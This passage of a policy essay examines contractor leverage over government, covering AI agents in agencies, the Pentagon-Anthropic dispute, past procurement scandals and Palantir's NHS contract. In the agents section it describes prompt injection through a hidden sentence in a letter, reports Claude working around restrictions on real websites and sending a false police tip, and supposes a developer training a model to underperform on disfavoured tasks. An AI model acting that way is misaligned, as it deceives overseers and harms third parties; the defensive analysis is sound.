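| A cloud company's government service | The cloud company | The cloud company, with the agency's approval if the contract requires it | The cloud company or the agency |
| The agency's own machines | The agency | The agency | The agency |

Each row down the table leaves the developer with less power, but the arrangement in the middle row shifts some of it to the cloud company. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Americans with clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands. This satisfied the rule that only cleared people touch the system, but the rule achieved very little because the escorts often lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said it would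 stop using China-based engineers for that work.

Running everything on its own machines costs an agency money and often leaves it with older models. The agency still needs the developer to supply each new version, but it can run its own tests before choosing when to install one, and it can return to an earlier one.

### Why logs and keys matter more than promises

In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let them forge proof that they had logged in to the accounts. The State Department noticed because it paid for a more expensive licence that recorded each time someone opened a message, and its analysts had set an alert for unusual patterns. Customers on cheaper licences didn't have those records. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, described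 the case and blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. By then Microsoft had agreed to give the records to more customers.

Microsoft had promised in its contract with every affected agency to protect the agency's data, but those promises did not affect when the agencies learned their data had been compromised. A supplier faces no penalty for breaking such a promise until someone can prove the breach, so a contractual penalty deters only to the extent that the agency is likely to detect one. Even if the State Department had held the encryption keys for its stored mail, the system would still have decrypted the messages for anyone who appeared to be a legitimate user.

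GSA's clause gives agencies part of what a log would contain. Suppliers must provide a summary of the steps a system took, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers, but only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. A supplier whose system records little can therefore comply without providing much information, so an agency should settle what the system will record before signing the contract.

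### Assessors whom suppliers pay

An agency can't inspect every cloud service itself, so the government has a shared approval scheme called FedRAMP. An accredited private firm tests each service against a list of security requirements, and officials use its report to decide whether to approve the service. The supplier chooses and pays the firm, so a firm known for being strict can expect fewer clients. GSA's clause relies on these assessments because it treats FedRAMP approval as a sign that a service is safe for government data.

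ProPublica reported in 2026 on FedRAMP's review of a Microsoft cloud service that handles sensitive government data. The reviewers had spent years asking for a full account of how the service encrypts information as it moves, and had not received one. The firms Microsoft paid to assess the service had privately told the reviewers that they couldn't get full information either. FedRAMP still approved the service at the end of 2024, in part because many agencies already depended on it. Lock-in had therefore weakened the security review as well as the agencies' bargaining position.

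Strong evidence on how to make auditors report honestly comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire their own auditors to measure pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly selected some plants, assigned each one an auditor paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their emissions.

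Cloud security is harder to measure than smoke, and a second assessor might honestly disagree with the first. But FedRAMP could copy most of the design. Suppliers would still pay for the assessment through a fee, and officials would choose the assessor.

### AI agents as users

An AI agent is a model that acts by itself over many steps, such as opening files, filling in forms and sending messages. It needs a login, and the easy choice is to let it use its user's. If the logs then show that a caseworker opened a file at 3 a.m., nobody can tell whether she or the agent did it. Giving all the agents one powerful shared account is also easy, but it is worse because the logs don't identify any individual user.

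A better arrangement gives each agent its own identity, a named official who is responsible for it, and credentials that cover one task and expire when the task ends. The agency also needs to limit how fast an agent can read files. A clerk who opens 40 files a day would take about five working years to get through 50,000, which an agent could read overnight. Permissions that were tolerable for a person can therefore let an agent copy the whole database.

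Agents can also follow instructions from the wrong person. A taxpayer's letter might contain a hidden sentence telling the agent to email the rest of the file somewhere, and models still sometimes do what such sentences say. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that the danger comes from combining the abilities to read private data, read text from outsiders, and send information out. An agency can deal with most of the risk by removing any one of these abilities from an agent, and for the tax agent the obvious one is sending.

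In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and the company's own work. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

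In one case in July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The false tip to the police went through a public form, so no rule about credentials would have stopped it, and the police could not have known that an AI wrote it. Only Anthropic could trace it, and doing so took two months. An AI agent inside a government agency would have credentials, so a tendency to work around restrictions would do more damage there. Logs help only if they are monitored, and because agents work so fast, that probably requires software that raises an alarm within minutes.

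Responsibility for what an AI agent opens is less clear than it should be. The Privacy Act's need-to-know exception covers an agency's officers and employees, and an AI agent is neither. The natural reading is that the employee who set the task made the disclosure, but that reading is strained when she approved a general instruction and the agent chose which files to open. Conflict-of-interest law and clearances don't apply to software. Until Congress or the courts settle this, an agency can make the named official answerable in its own rules for what the agent opens, and can require the supplier to answer for faults in the model.

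### When a supplier restricts the state

The contract terms so far protect the government from its supplier, but some also give officials leverage over the supplier. GSA's clause lets the government suspend a model at any time and assess it for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that the final version leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, but still "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor.

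The March draft went further and would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA had dropped this by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The March wording closely resembles the central term in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had become public days before the draft appeared.

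Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February because it wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals court's opinion.

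The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the commanders under them, not software companies, are accountable for how the country fights, and that Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. If each supplier adds its own limits, an officer planning an operation has to consult a private company's policy, which the company can change. The Pentagon also feared what Anthropic could train into later versions of Claude, and this argument won in the appeals court. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

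Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its own product. Amodei argued in February that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved. He also argued that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI, since agencies can legally buy data about Americans that a model could assemble into detailed profiles. "Any lawful use" limits the government less than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers initially decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret. Companies may also ordinarily choose what they sell. Anthropic disclosed its two restrictions, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere.

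The Pentagon has the stronger case on the narrow question of who should decide how the military uses a tool, provided the supplier can refuse the contract. Nobody would want a company to override a lawful order halfway through an operation, and the evidence in court was that Anthropic couldn't. It is harder to say whether the government may do more than decline to do business with the supplier. The designation also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. This has a practical reason, since a model built into a contractor's software is still in the Pentagon's supply chain. But it makes refusing the government's terms far more expensive for a supplier than losing a contract.

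The California and Washington courts reached different results partly because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the California judge found retaliation and also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. The Washington court applied a 2018 law on procurement security.

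In its 13 October petition for a rehearing by the full Washington court, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are few to predict from, but the split between the two courts makes a rehearing more likely.

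In the meantime, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude. Other AI developers now know that openly asking for a limit on military use can lead to exclusion, and some will drop the limits they would have asked for. A less scrupulous developer could agree to any lawful use but train its model to perform badly at tasks the developer objects to, and the Pentagon would then have to find the restriction by testing.

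## Past cases of contractors gaining a hold on government

Most disputes over AI companies' access to government are recent, and several are still in court, so they don't yet show how long a supplier can misuse its position before anyone notices, or what penalties it faces afterwards. Four older scandals offer better evidence. A partner at the accounting firm PwC Australia passed the government's confidential tax plans to colleagues who sold tax advice. The consulting firm McKinsey advised the American drug regulator while working for opioid makers. Boeing hired relatives of an Air Force official who was handling its contracts, and later hired the official herself. In the US Coast Guard's Deepwater programme, two contractors managed the purchase of their own products.

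### PwC Australia

Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC, signed a confidentiality agreement with the Australian Treasury on 11 December 2013. He then joined a group advising on new laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies, and also advised the Board of Taxation, another government body. The Treasury had good reason to consult him, since people who arrange companies' taxes can spot loopholes in a draft law. But by 2015 he led PwC's international tax practice, which advised the kind of company the laws targeted.

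Collins told PwC partners in Australia and overseas what the government was planning, according to the Australian Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023). The firm used the information to market ways around the Multinational Anti-Avoidance Law, which took effect on 1 January 2016. The first stage of one sales campaign, Project North America, earned PwC at least A$2.5 million. The breach put A$180 million of tax a year at risk, so repaying the fees would have covered only a small part of the possible harm.

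The Treasury relied mainly on Collins's signed promises of confidentiality. He signed two more agreements, in April 2016 and February 2018, but the Treasury couldn't see PwC's internal email and had no easy way to find out that he had broken his word. Australian law also required PwC to manage its conflicts of interest and to report breaches to the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax agents. The board later found the firm's arrangements inadequate and said that PwC had never reported the breach. In April 2015, after the breaches had begun, Collins appeared at a Senate hearing on tax avoidance beside a senior colleague, Tom Seymour, who told the senators that he had "the utmost faith in the ethical standards" of PwC's people.

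The tax office discovered the breach while investigating companies that were working around the new law. It had noticed the practice by April 2016, and later that year it demanded documents from the big four accounting firms. PwC resisted with thousands of claims that its papers were confidential legal advice. At the end of 2017, tax officials found emails suggesting that Collins had leaked the Treasury's plans. Tax secrecy law, which protects taxpayers' files, stopped them from giving the Treasury the details, so they expressed only general concerns. In February 2018, Collins signed his third agreement.

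Progress was slow even after that. Federal police looked at selected documents in 2018, and about a year later they and the tax office concluded that there was not enough evidence for a formal investigation. The tax office referred Collins to the board in July 2020, the board started investigating in January 2021, and it published its sanctions in December 2022. The board ended his registration as a tax agent and barred him from reapplying for two years. It also required PwC to train its staff, keep better records of conflicts of interest and report to the board twice a year.

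The consequences became much more serious once the public could read the emails. In May 2023 a Senate committee published 144 heavily redacted pages of them, which the board had supplied in answer to a senator's question. Seymour, by then chief executive, stood down six days later. PwC sent nine partners on leave, and the Treasury asked the police to consider a criminal investigation. The firm gave the Senate the names of 63 people who had received at least one email containing the confidential information, though it said receiving an email did not prove wrongdoing. It promised to separate its government work from the rest of the business, then sold that work to an investment firm for A$1.

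### McKinsey and the drug regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States and monitors their safety. Between 2008 and 2022 it paid McKinsey more than $140 million for work on 76 contracts. About $40 million came from the centre that approves new drugs, including opioids. Between 2004 and 2019 McKinsey also took on at least 75 projects for Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid OxyContin. *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, identifies at least 22 consultants who worked for both the FDA and opioid makers, some of them at the same time.

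McKinsey used its government work to win private clients. In January 2014 two partners emailed Purdue's new chief executive that the firm's capability rested on "who we know and what we know", and said the FDA had been a client for more than five years. A week later McKinsey began preparing Purdue for an FDA advisory committee on a new opioid, a project for which it had proposed a fee of $800,000.

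Some McKinsey consultants worked on the same subject for both the FDA and Purdue, the maker of OxyContin. In 2011 at least four people on a $1.8 million FDA contract about drug safety were also working for Purdue. One Purdue project was to write scripts for a meeting with the FDA about the safety of OxyContin for children. In 2016 a partner encouraged colleagues to tell Purdue about McKinsey's work on Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drugs already on sale, because it would be "v useful for them in opioids". Two years later consultants noted that a claim about opioids had appeared in a speech by the FDA's commissioner. They wrote that a colleague who had worked for both the agency and an opioid maker had "made it up entirely".

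McKinsey's *Statement on report by the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022) said that the firm's FDA work concerned organisation, processes and technology, and that it had not advised on regulatory decisions or particular drugs. A firm that helps to organise a drug-safety office can affect what the office looks for, which weakens this defence. Still, the documents are better evidence of what McKinsey sold to Purdue than of any change in how the FDA treated opioids.

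McKinsey's work for both the FDA and Purdue was a clear case of impaired objectivity, which the federal rules on organizational conflicts of interest should have exposed. McKinsey gave the committee staffing records for 37 of its FDA projects. Ten of them fell under a contract in which the firm warranted that it knew of no conflict of interest and promised to report any that arose. The FDA told senators that it relied on contractors to assess and report their own conflicts, and that it knew of no such report from McKinsey on those ten projects. McKinsey's policy was to keep disclosures to "what is absolutely necessary". The firm said its proposals had often mentioned its experience in the drug industry, but that would not have told an FDA official that a consultant was also helping Purdue prepare for a meeting with the agency.

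The FDA says it learned from the press in early 2021 that McKinsey had worked for opioid makers. By then the agency had been paying the firm for about 13 years. In February 2021 McKinsey agreed to pay $573 million to settle claims by 53 attorneys general over its promotion of opioids, and a House committee began investigating the firm that November.

In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey*. The firm admitted not telling the FDA that consultants on a safety-monitoring project had also worked for Purdue at around the same time. To win that work, McKinsey had told the FDA that it had a policy that would keep its consultants off other competitively sensitive projects for a significant period,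 according to *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Brian Boynton Delivers Remarks*.

Most of the settlement concerned McKinsey's help in selling OxyContin. The department announced a single figure, over $323 million, for the civil claims about prescriptions and the FDA, so it is unclear how much was for the hidden conflict. A former senior partner, Martin Elling, pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice in January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Partner at McKinsey & Company Pleads Guilty* (2025). Prosecutors said he had removed Purdue material from his laptop. Eight months after the House report, Congress ordered the conflict-of-interest rules that are still unfinished.

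### Boeing and Darleen Druyun

Darleen Druyun was the Air Force's top career procurement official from 1993 until November 2002. In 2000 she asked Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, to help find jobs for her daughter's boyfriend and then for her daughter. Boeing had hired both by November that year. The court's statement of facts in Sears's case quotes many of the emails that followed (U.S. Department of Justice, 2004).

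In September 2002 the daughter emailed Sears that Druyun was about to retire and was interviewing with Lockheed Martin, Boeing's main competitor. Druyun couldn't talk to Boeing yet, the email explained, because she was overseeing the Air Force's negotiations to lease 100 refuelling tankers from Boeing for about $20 billion. On 17 October Sears met Druyun alone at Orlando airport for about half an hour. She told him that she had not stepped aside from Boeing matters and that they should not be discussing a job. They discussed one anyway, including the salary, and then problems with the F-22 fighter, on which Boeing was a subcontractor. The next day Sears told Boeing's other top executives about a "non-meeting" and recommended offering her $250,000 a year and a $50,000 bonus. Five days after the Orlando meeting, Druyun took part in a Pentagon meeting about a fair price for the tankers.

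When she first pleaded guilty, Druyun maintained that the job talks had not affected her decisions. She later admitted that both the talks and the jobs for her family had influenced them. *Darleen Druyun*, a paper by an Air Force lawyer (Branstetter, 2005), summarises her admissions. She agreed to a higher price for the tankers than she thought they were worth, partly as a "parting gift" to Boeing. Favours from the company also influenced a settlement of about $412 million over C-17 transport aircraft, the award of a $4 billion contract to upgrade C-130s, and a $100 million payment for NATO's radar planes.

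Section 208, the criminal statute on officials' conflicts of interest, should have kept Druyun out of Boeing's business while she was negotiating a job there. She knew the rule, because she formally disqualified herself from matters involving Lockheed Martin on 26 August 2002, but she did not do the same for Boeing until 5 November, ten days before she retired. The statute also does not count the interests of an adult daughter or her boyfriend as the official's own, so by itself it did not stop Druyun from choosing Boeing for the C-130 contract in 2001, before her own job talks had begun.

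The evaluators who scored the bids should have been a second check, but she overrode them, according to *Air Force Procurement* (Gordon, 2005), testimony by a GAO lawyer. She had the C-130 team brief her in Washington five times and directed changes to its ratings, many of which favoured Boeing. When evaluators wrote that one of Boeing's methods tended to cause problems, she had them cross it out and write "Boeing will work out details post award". The contracting officer told the team to delete comments that suggested ratings, because a mismatch with the final rating would be "protest fodder". In a competition for a small bomb, the Air Force dropped most of the requirements for hitting moving targets, where Lockheed was strong and Boeing weak, and then chose Boeing. As with Alder's scoring weights, an outsider who saw only the final requirements might have noticed nothing wrong.

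In the summer of 2003 Congress and the press began asking about the tanker deal and Druyun's new job. When Boeing hired outside lawyers to investigate, Druyun emailed Sears the account she planned to give them, which left out the Orlando meeting. Boeing fired both of them that November. Druyun pleaded guilty in April 2004, and according to press reports that Branstetter cites, she admitted the favouritism only after failing a lie-detector test. In October a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison and seven in community confinement and fined her $5,000, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004). The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Sears received four months in prison and a $250,000 fine.

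The losing bidders for the C-130 work learned of her bias more than three years after the award. GAO upheld their protests but recommended reopening only the installation phase, because the Air Force argued that starting over would be bad for taxpayers and national security. GAO also asked the Air Force to study holding a full new competition.

Boeing paid $615 million in June 2006, then a record for procurement fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006). The payment also settled a separate allegation that Boeing had obtained more than 22,000 pages of Lockheed's documents while the two competed to launch satellites. The government had already cancelled the tanker lease. McNulty told senators in *Statement of Deputy Attorney General Paul J. McNulty* that Druyun's admissions did not establish any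 specific loss, and that the government could not feasibly end the contracts at issue, some of which Boeing would probably be performing until at least 2020.

### The Coast Guard's Deepwater programme

In June 2002 the Coast Guard hired a single company, Integrated Coast Guard Systems, to replace or modernise more than 90 cutters and 200 aircraft. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman jointly owned the company. The Coast Guard expected the work to cost $17 billion over 30 years. It specified the results it wanted, and the company decided which ships, aircraft and electronics would achieve them.

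The owners were also the two main subcontractors. GAO's *Contract Management* (2004) found that they alone decided whether to hold a competition for each item or supply it themselves. The company's guidance encouraged but did not require them to seek competing bids, and some firms that had joined the team at the bidding stage kept their share of the work without competing for it. The Coast Guard did not measure how much competition took place, so it could not tell whether it was paying too much.

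The contract itself impaired the company's objectivity, and only close supervision by the Coast Guard could have controlled the problem. The Coast Guard supervised mainly through joint teams that were short of staff and training. The teams included employees of the company and its subcontractors, so contractors were helping to oversee themselves. After the first year the Coast Guard rated the company's performance at 87% and paid it $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million bonus, despite documented problems with schedules, performance and costs. The rating left out comments from the specialist who monitored the ships. Officials also told GAO that they couldn't realistically end the contract without revising the whole plan, because the company had proposed all the equipment.

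These problems were public knowledge. GAO had called the plan "risky" in 2001, before the Coast Guard signed the contract, and its 2004 audit was public. The Coast Guard accepted the audit's recommendations but left the company in charge for three more years. It changed its mind because a series of projects failed, including eight lengthened patrol boats that it took out of service in 2006 when their hulls were buckling. The Congressional Research Service (2007) listed the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, GAO, the Defense Acquisition University and several members of Congress among the programme's critics.

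On 17 April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take over the lead role itself. Its commandant acknowledged that the service had relied too heavily on contractors to do the government's work, according to GAO's *Coast Guard*. The next day the press reported a Justice Department investigation, the Congressional Research Service noted. The Coast Guard decided to buy future ships and aircraft individually through competition, and set the programme's cost at $24.2 billion, according to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2009). Contractors were not responsible for all of the increase in cost, because the service had taken on wider duties after the attacks of September 2001. In 2010 Congress barred the Coast Guard from using private companies as lead integrators, with some exceptions.

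An agency could easily repeat the arrangement with AI by hiring a developer to design its systems and letting the developer decide whether to put its own model in them.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Way in | Failed safeguard | How it was discovered | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC Australia | A partner on a confidential Treasury advisory group | Confidentiality agreements, and the firm's duty to report breaches | Tax officials investigating avoidance schemes found emails | Two-year ban for the partner, compulsory reforms for the firm |
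| McKinsey | Consulting contracts with the FDA | The firm's own declaration that it had no conflicts | Press reports in 2021, then a congressional investigation | $650 million, mostly for its opioid sales advice |
| Boeing | Jobs for an official and her family | Recusal under § 208, and independent scoring of bids | Questions from Congress and the press | Prison for two people, and $615 million that also covered a rival's documents |
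| Deepwater | Control over the programme's purchasing | Supervision by the Coast Guard | Public audits, then failed projects | Loss of the lead role |

At PwC, McKinsey and Boeing, the safeguard relied on the person or firm with the conflict to report it. Collins promised not to share information, McKinsey declared that it had no conflict, and Druyun had to disqualify herself. Such rules work for people who want to comply, and they make later punishment easier because a false declaration is easier to prove than a biased decision. But they don't tell the agency anything the other side wants to hide. Many of the safeguards that now apply to AI developers work the same way. They rely on a manager on leave from an AI company to recuse herself, and on a company banned from training on government data to comply.

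Deepwater, by contrast, failed because the Coast Guard lacked a way to replace the contractor and enough skilled staff to make its own purchasing decisions. Disclosing the conflict of interest would have added nothing, because the agency had knowingly accepted it and congressional auditors had explained the risk.

Concealed conduct took years to come to light. The public learned of PwC's conduct about seven years after the tax law took effect, although tax officials had seen warning signs five years earlier. The FDA learned of McKinsey's opioid clients roughly ten years after consultants on the agency's drug-safety contract began working for Purdue at the same time. The Boeing case surfaced faster, with the first questions coming just under three years after the company hired Druyun's relatives, probably because a $20 billion lease attracts attention and Druyun joined the company so soon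 after negotiating it. None of the three misled agencies discovered the problem through its own checks. The people who did discover it had the power to demand documents or a reason to publish them, and most of what they found was emails.

All four cases are well known because someone exposed them, so they can't show how often safeguards fail. A consultant who declared a conflict and moved to another project would not have made the news, and neither would a leak that nobody found. The delays above probably understate how long a typical breach lasts, because they exclude breaches that are still secret. The sample also favours people who wrote things down, since an executive who only remembers what he heard may leave no evidence.

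None of the four suppliers sold general-purpose AI, which could make misuse of government information harder or easier to discover. PwC and McKinsey needed people to carry information from a government client to a commercial one, and those people left a record in their emails to each other. An AI developer could learn what an agency is working on from records of how officials use its model, with far fewer people involved. But an agency that keeps its own logs can see exactly what the model received, which the Australian Treasury could not do with Collins.

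## How Britain and the European Union limit the same access

Most of the AI developers that supply the American government also sell to European governments. American ethics law mainly punishes individual officials who break it, while Britain and the European Union rely more on procurement and data protection law, which place duties on both the public buyer and the supplier.

### Britain's rules on conflicts

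The *Procurement Act 2023* governs British public purchases above certain values. Its conflict-of-interest rules apply to such purchases begun on or after 24 February 2025, according to Procurement Portal's *Conflicts Assessment Template*. The buying authority must take all reasonable steps to find conflicts. These can involve personal, professional or financial interests, whereas § 208 covers only financial ones. The rules cover anyone acting for the authority, any minister involved, and anyone who influences a decision. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance* (2024) on the Act lists secondees from private companies among the people to check.

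If a conflict gives a supplier an unfair advantage, the authority must remove the advantage, perhaps by moving an official to other work or giving every bidder the same information. If it can't, or the supplier won't cooperate, it must exclude the supplier, which was optional under the previous rules. Alder, the invented developer that designed a test and then bid on it, would probably count as someone who influenced the decision. An American agency head could waive the conflict in writing, but a British department has no general waiver. In exceptional cases, the department can award a contract directly to an excluded supplier if it sees an overriding public interest.

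The authority must write a conflicts assessment before it advertises the contract and confirm in its public notices that it has done so. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, so rivals may not learn what it found. The duty falls on the authority, so an official who hides her shares commits no offence under the Act itself, though she might be liable under fraud or bribery law.

These rules apply only to a purchase. If the engineer learns how the tax agency's software fails and returns to her company before the agency decides to replace the software, she may not count as taking part in the purchase. The agency would then have to rely on its general duty to treat bidders alike, for instance by telling all of them about the faults she saw.

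### Secondees and former ministers

A company employee usually enters the British civil service on secondment. Her company remains her employer, and the department often reimburses her salary. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment on merit, lets departments take secondees without open competition, normally for up to two years. The secondment agreement sets most of her obligations on confidentiality and outside interests, so these safeguards depend largely on how well the department drafts it. No British statute bars her from information of commercial value to her company, whereas the law behind the Pentagon's exchange programme barred its visitors from such information.

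Britain had its own scandal over officials with two employers in 2021. The public learned that Bill Crothers had become a part-time adviser to the finance firm Greensill Capital in 2015, while he was the government's chief commercial officer. The Cabinet Office had approved the job. Because he took it before he left government, he did not apply to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then advised on former officials' jobs.

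That committee could recommend conditions but could not punish anyone who ignored them. The government abolished it in October 2025 and divided its work. The Civil Service Commission now deals with the most senior officials and special advisers, and the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards deals with former ministers. For two years after leaving office, they must ask for advice before taking a job, and the advice can include a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Ministers who seriously break the rules can now face a demand to repay their severance, which is three months of ministerial pay, an amount an AI company could easily cover.

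One of the old committee's last cases was that of Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, who became a part-time adviser to two AI suppliers, Microsoft and Anthropic, in October 2025. The committee told him not to use privileged information from office, and not to lobby the government for the companies or advise them on government contracts until July 2026, two years after he left. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run its programme for governments, long after the rules had stopped applying to him. The system could still have advised someone in Dan Driscoll's position to wait before joining OpenAI.

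### Agreements without a tender

The British science department signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. It also announced an arrangement with Google Cloud that July. The memorandums are non-binding statements of intent.

Anthropic's agreement concerns using Claude to help people find public information and services. OpenAI's is broader. OpenAI and the government would look for uses in areas such as justice, defence and education, and OpenAI would share technical information with the government's AI Security Institute and explore investing in British data centres. Google mainly offered to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030 and to have technical experts from Google DeepMind work with government teams. None of the three arrangements transfers government data by itself, and projects that use personal data must still comply with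 data protection law.

The British government did not put any of these partnerships out to tender, because it was not formally buying anything. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, officials call them "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to develop the tools further instead of using them off the shelf. That is a fair description of some of the work, such as Consult, the government's own software for sorting public responses to its consultations, which runs on an OpenAI model.

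The conflict rules apply only once a procurement begins. Before anyone has to write a conflicts assessment, a developer's engineers could spend a year learning a department's needs and influencing how it sees them. Involving several developers helps because officials can compare them, but it doesn't help a smaller company that was never invited.

### Palantir and the NHS

Palantir doesn't build advanced models, but an AI developer could easily have the same role in England's National Health Service (NHS). Palantir's software, Foundry, runs the Federated Data Platform, which links records that hospitals keep in separate systems. Staff can use the platform to match a patient awaiting surgery with a free operating theatre, for example. Each hospital trust controls its own version, and NHS England, the national body, runs another.

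NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group led by Palantir that included Accenture and PwC. It could be worth up to £330 million over seven years. The notice on Contracts Finder (2024) lists a value of £182 million and a first term ending in February 2027. NHS England held a competition this time, using a procedure in which the buyer discusses possible solutions with bidders before they make final offers.

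Critics of Palantir's contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform object to the work it had earlier won without competition. Palantir had no record with the NHS until the pandemic, when it won the Covid Datastore contract without competition, according to *The NHS's multi-million pound deal with Palantir*, a guide by the campaign group Foxglove. The Next Web's *NHS England admits its paperwork hid that Palantir staff can see identifiable* puts the value of Palantir's uncompeted pandemic contracts at £60 million. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform* gives the official reply that NHS England could not legally exclude a lawfully established supplier that was able to bid. The Procurement Act 2023 would probably not have changed this, because its definition of a conflict of interest doesn't cover having held an earlier contract.

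Palantir's only right under the contract is to provide the service. It cannot market NHS data, even in anonymised form, or use it to develop products, and NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists training an AI model as an example of a forbidden use. The data must stay in Britain, and supplier staff based abroad may not access it. The NHS owns the data model it commissioned, while Palantir keeps Foundry. These are good terms, and on anonymised data they go further than data protection law. HSJ, a health management journal, reported that the contract was first published with everything in its section on personal data blacked out except the title. The full text came out months later.

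The contract terms proved more reliable than the documents on who could open the files. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before risky processing, describing the data, the people with access and the safeguards. In its assessment for the National Data Integration Tenant, where it prepares identifiable records before removing names, NHS England said that only NHS staff could see them. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported a plan to give outside staff, including Palantir's, administrator roles instead of approving their access case by case, according to Digital Health's *Palantir to be granted 'unlimited access' to NHS patient data* (2026).

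NHS England then admitted that the assessment was wrong and apologised. In its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, NHS England said three Palantir engineers had administrator access to support the system around the clock, and 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access to particular projects. These engineers need government security clearance. NHS England rechecks outside administrators every three months, audits the logs monthly, and says engineers do not routinely open patient data.

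Three administrators is not many for a national system, and the controls look far better than those at OPM in early 2025. But the National Data Guardian (2026), who advises on the use of health data, learned about the contractors only after the press did, even though she had reviewed the assessment alongside the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. She said she could not independently verify that the contractors needed the access. She has no power to investigate or enforce, and her review had depended on NHS England describing its own system correctly.

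The evidence on benefits is also disputed. According to NHS figures reported in Koopman's *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to* (2026), a hospital tool cut delays by as much as 28%. Good Law Project, which has campaigned against the contract, says in *WIN* (2026) that 29 trusts supposedly benefiting from the system had not used it, and that the statistics regulator had called one of the government's figures misleading. Imperial College London is leading an independent review, but the final report is due in 2029, after the government expects to have chosen the next supplier.

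Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reported that a health minister linked distrust of Palantir to about 60,000 more people opting out of NHS data sharing in four months. That opt-out covers research and planning, so the loss affects medical researchers, not Palantir.

### Extending the contract to escape it

The government could have let Palantir's NHS contract lapse at a break in early 2027. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the company's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness" and urged ministers to use the break (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The Health and Social Care Committee made the same request in July. On 16 November the health minister James Frith instead announced a two-year extension to March 2029, calling it "a bridge, not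 the destination". According to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026), he did not say whether Palantir could bid for the replacement contract.

A government review reportedly found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, replied that this was unnecessary because the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. Extending the contract or using the full support period would each keep Palantir involved until early 2029. Under an extension, though, Palantir would remain the continuing supplier and be free to add users during those two years, rather than handing over.

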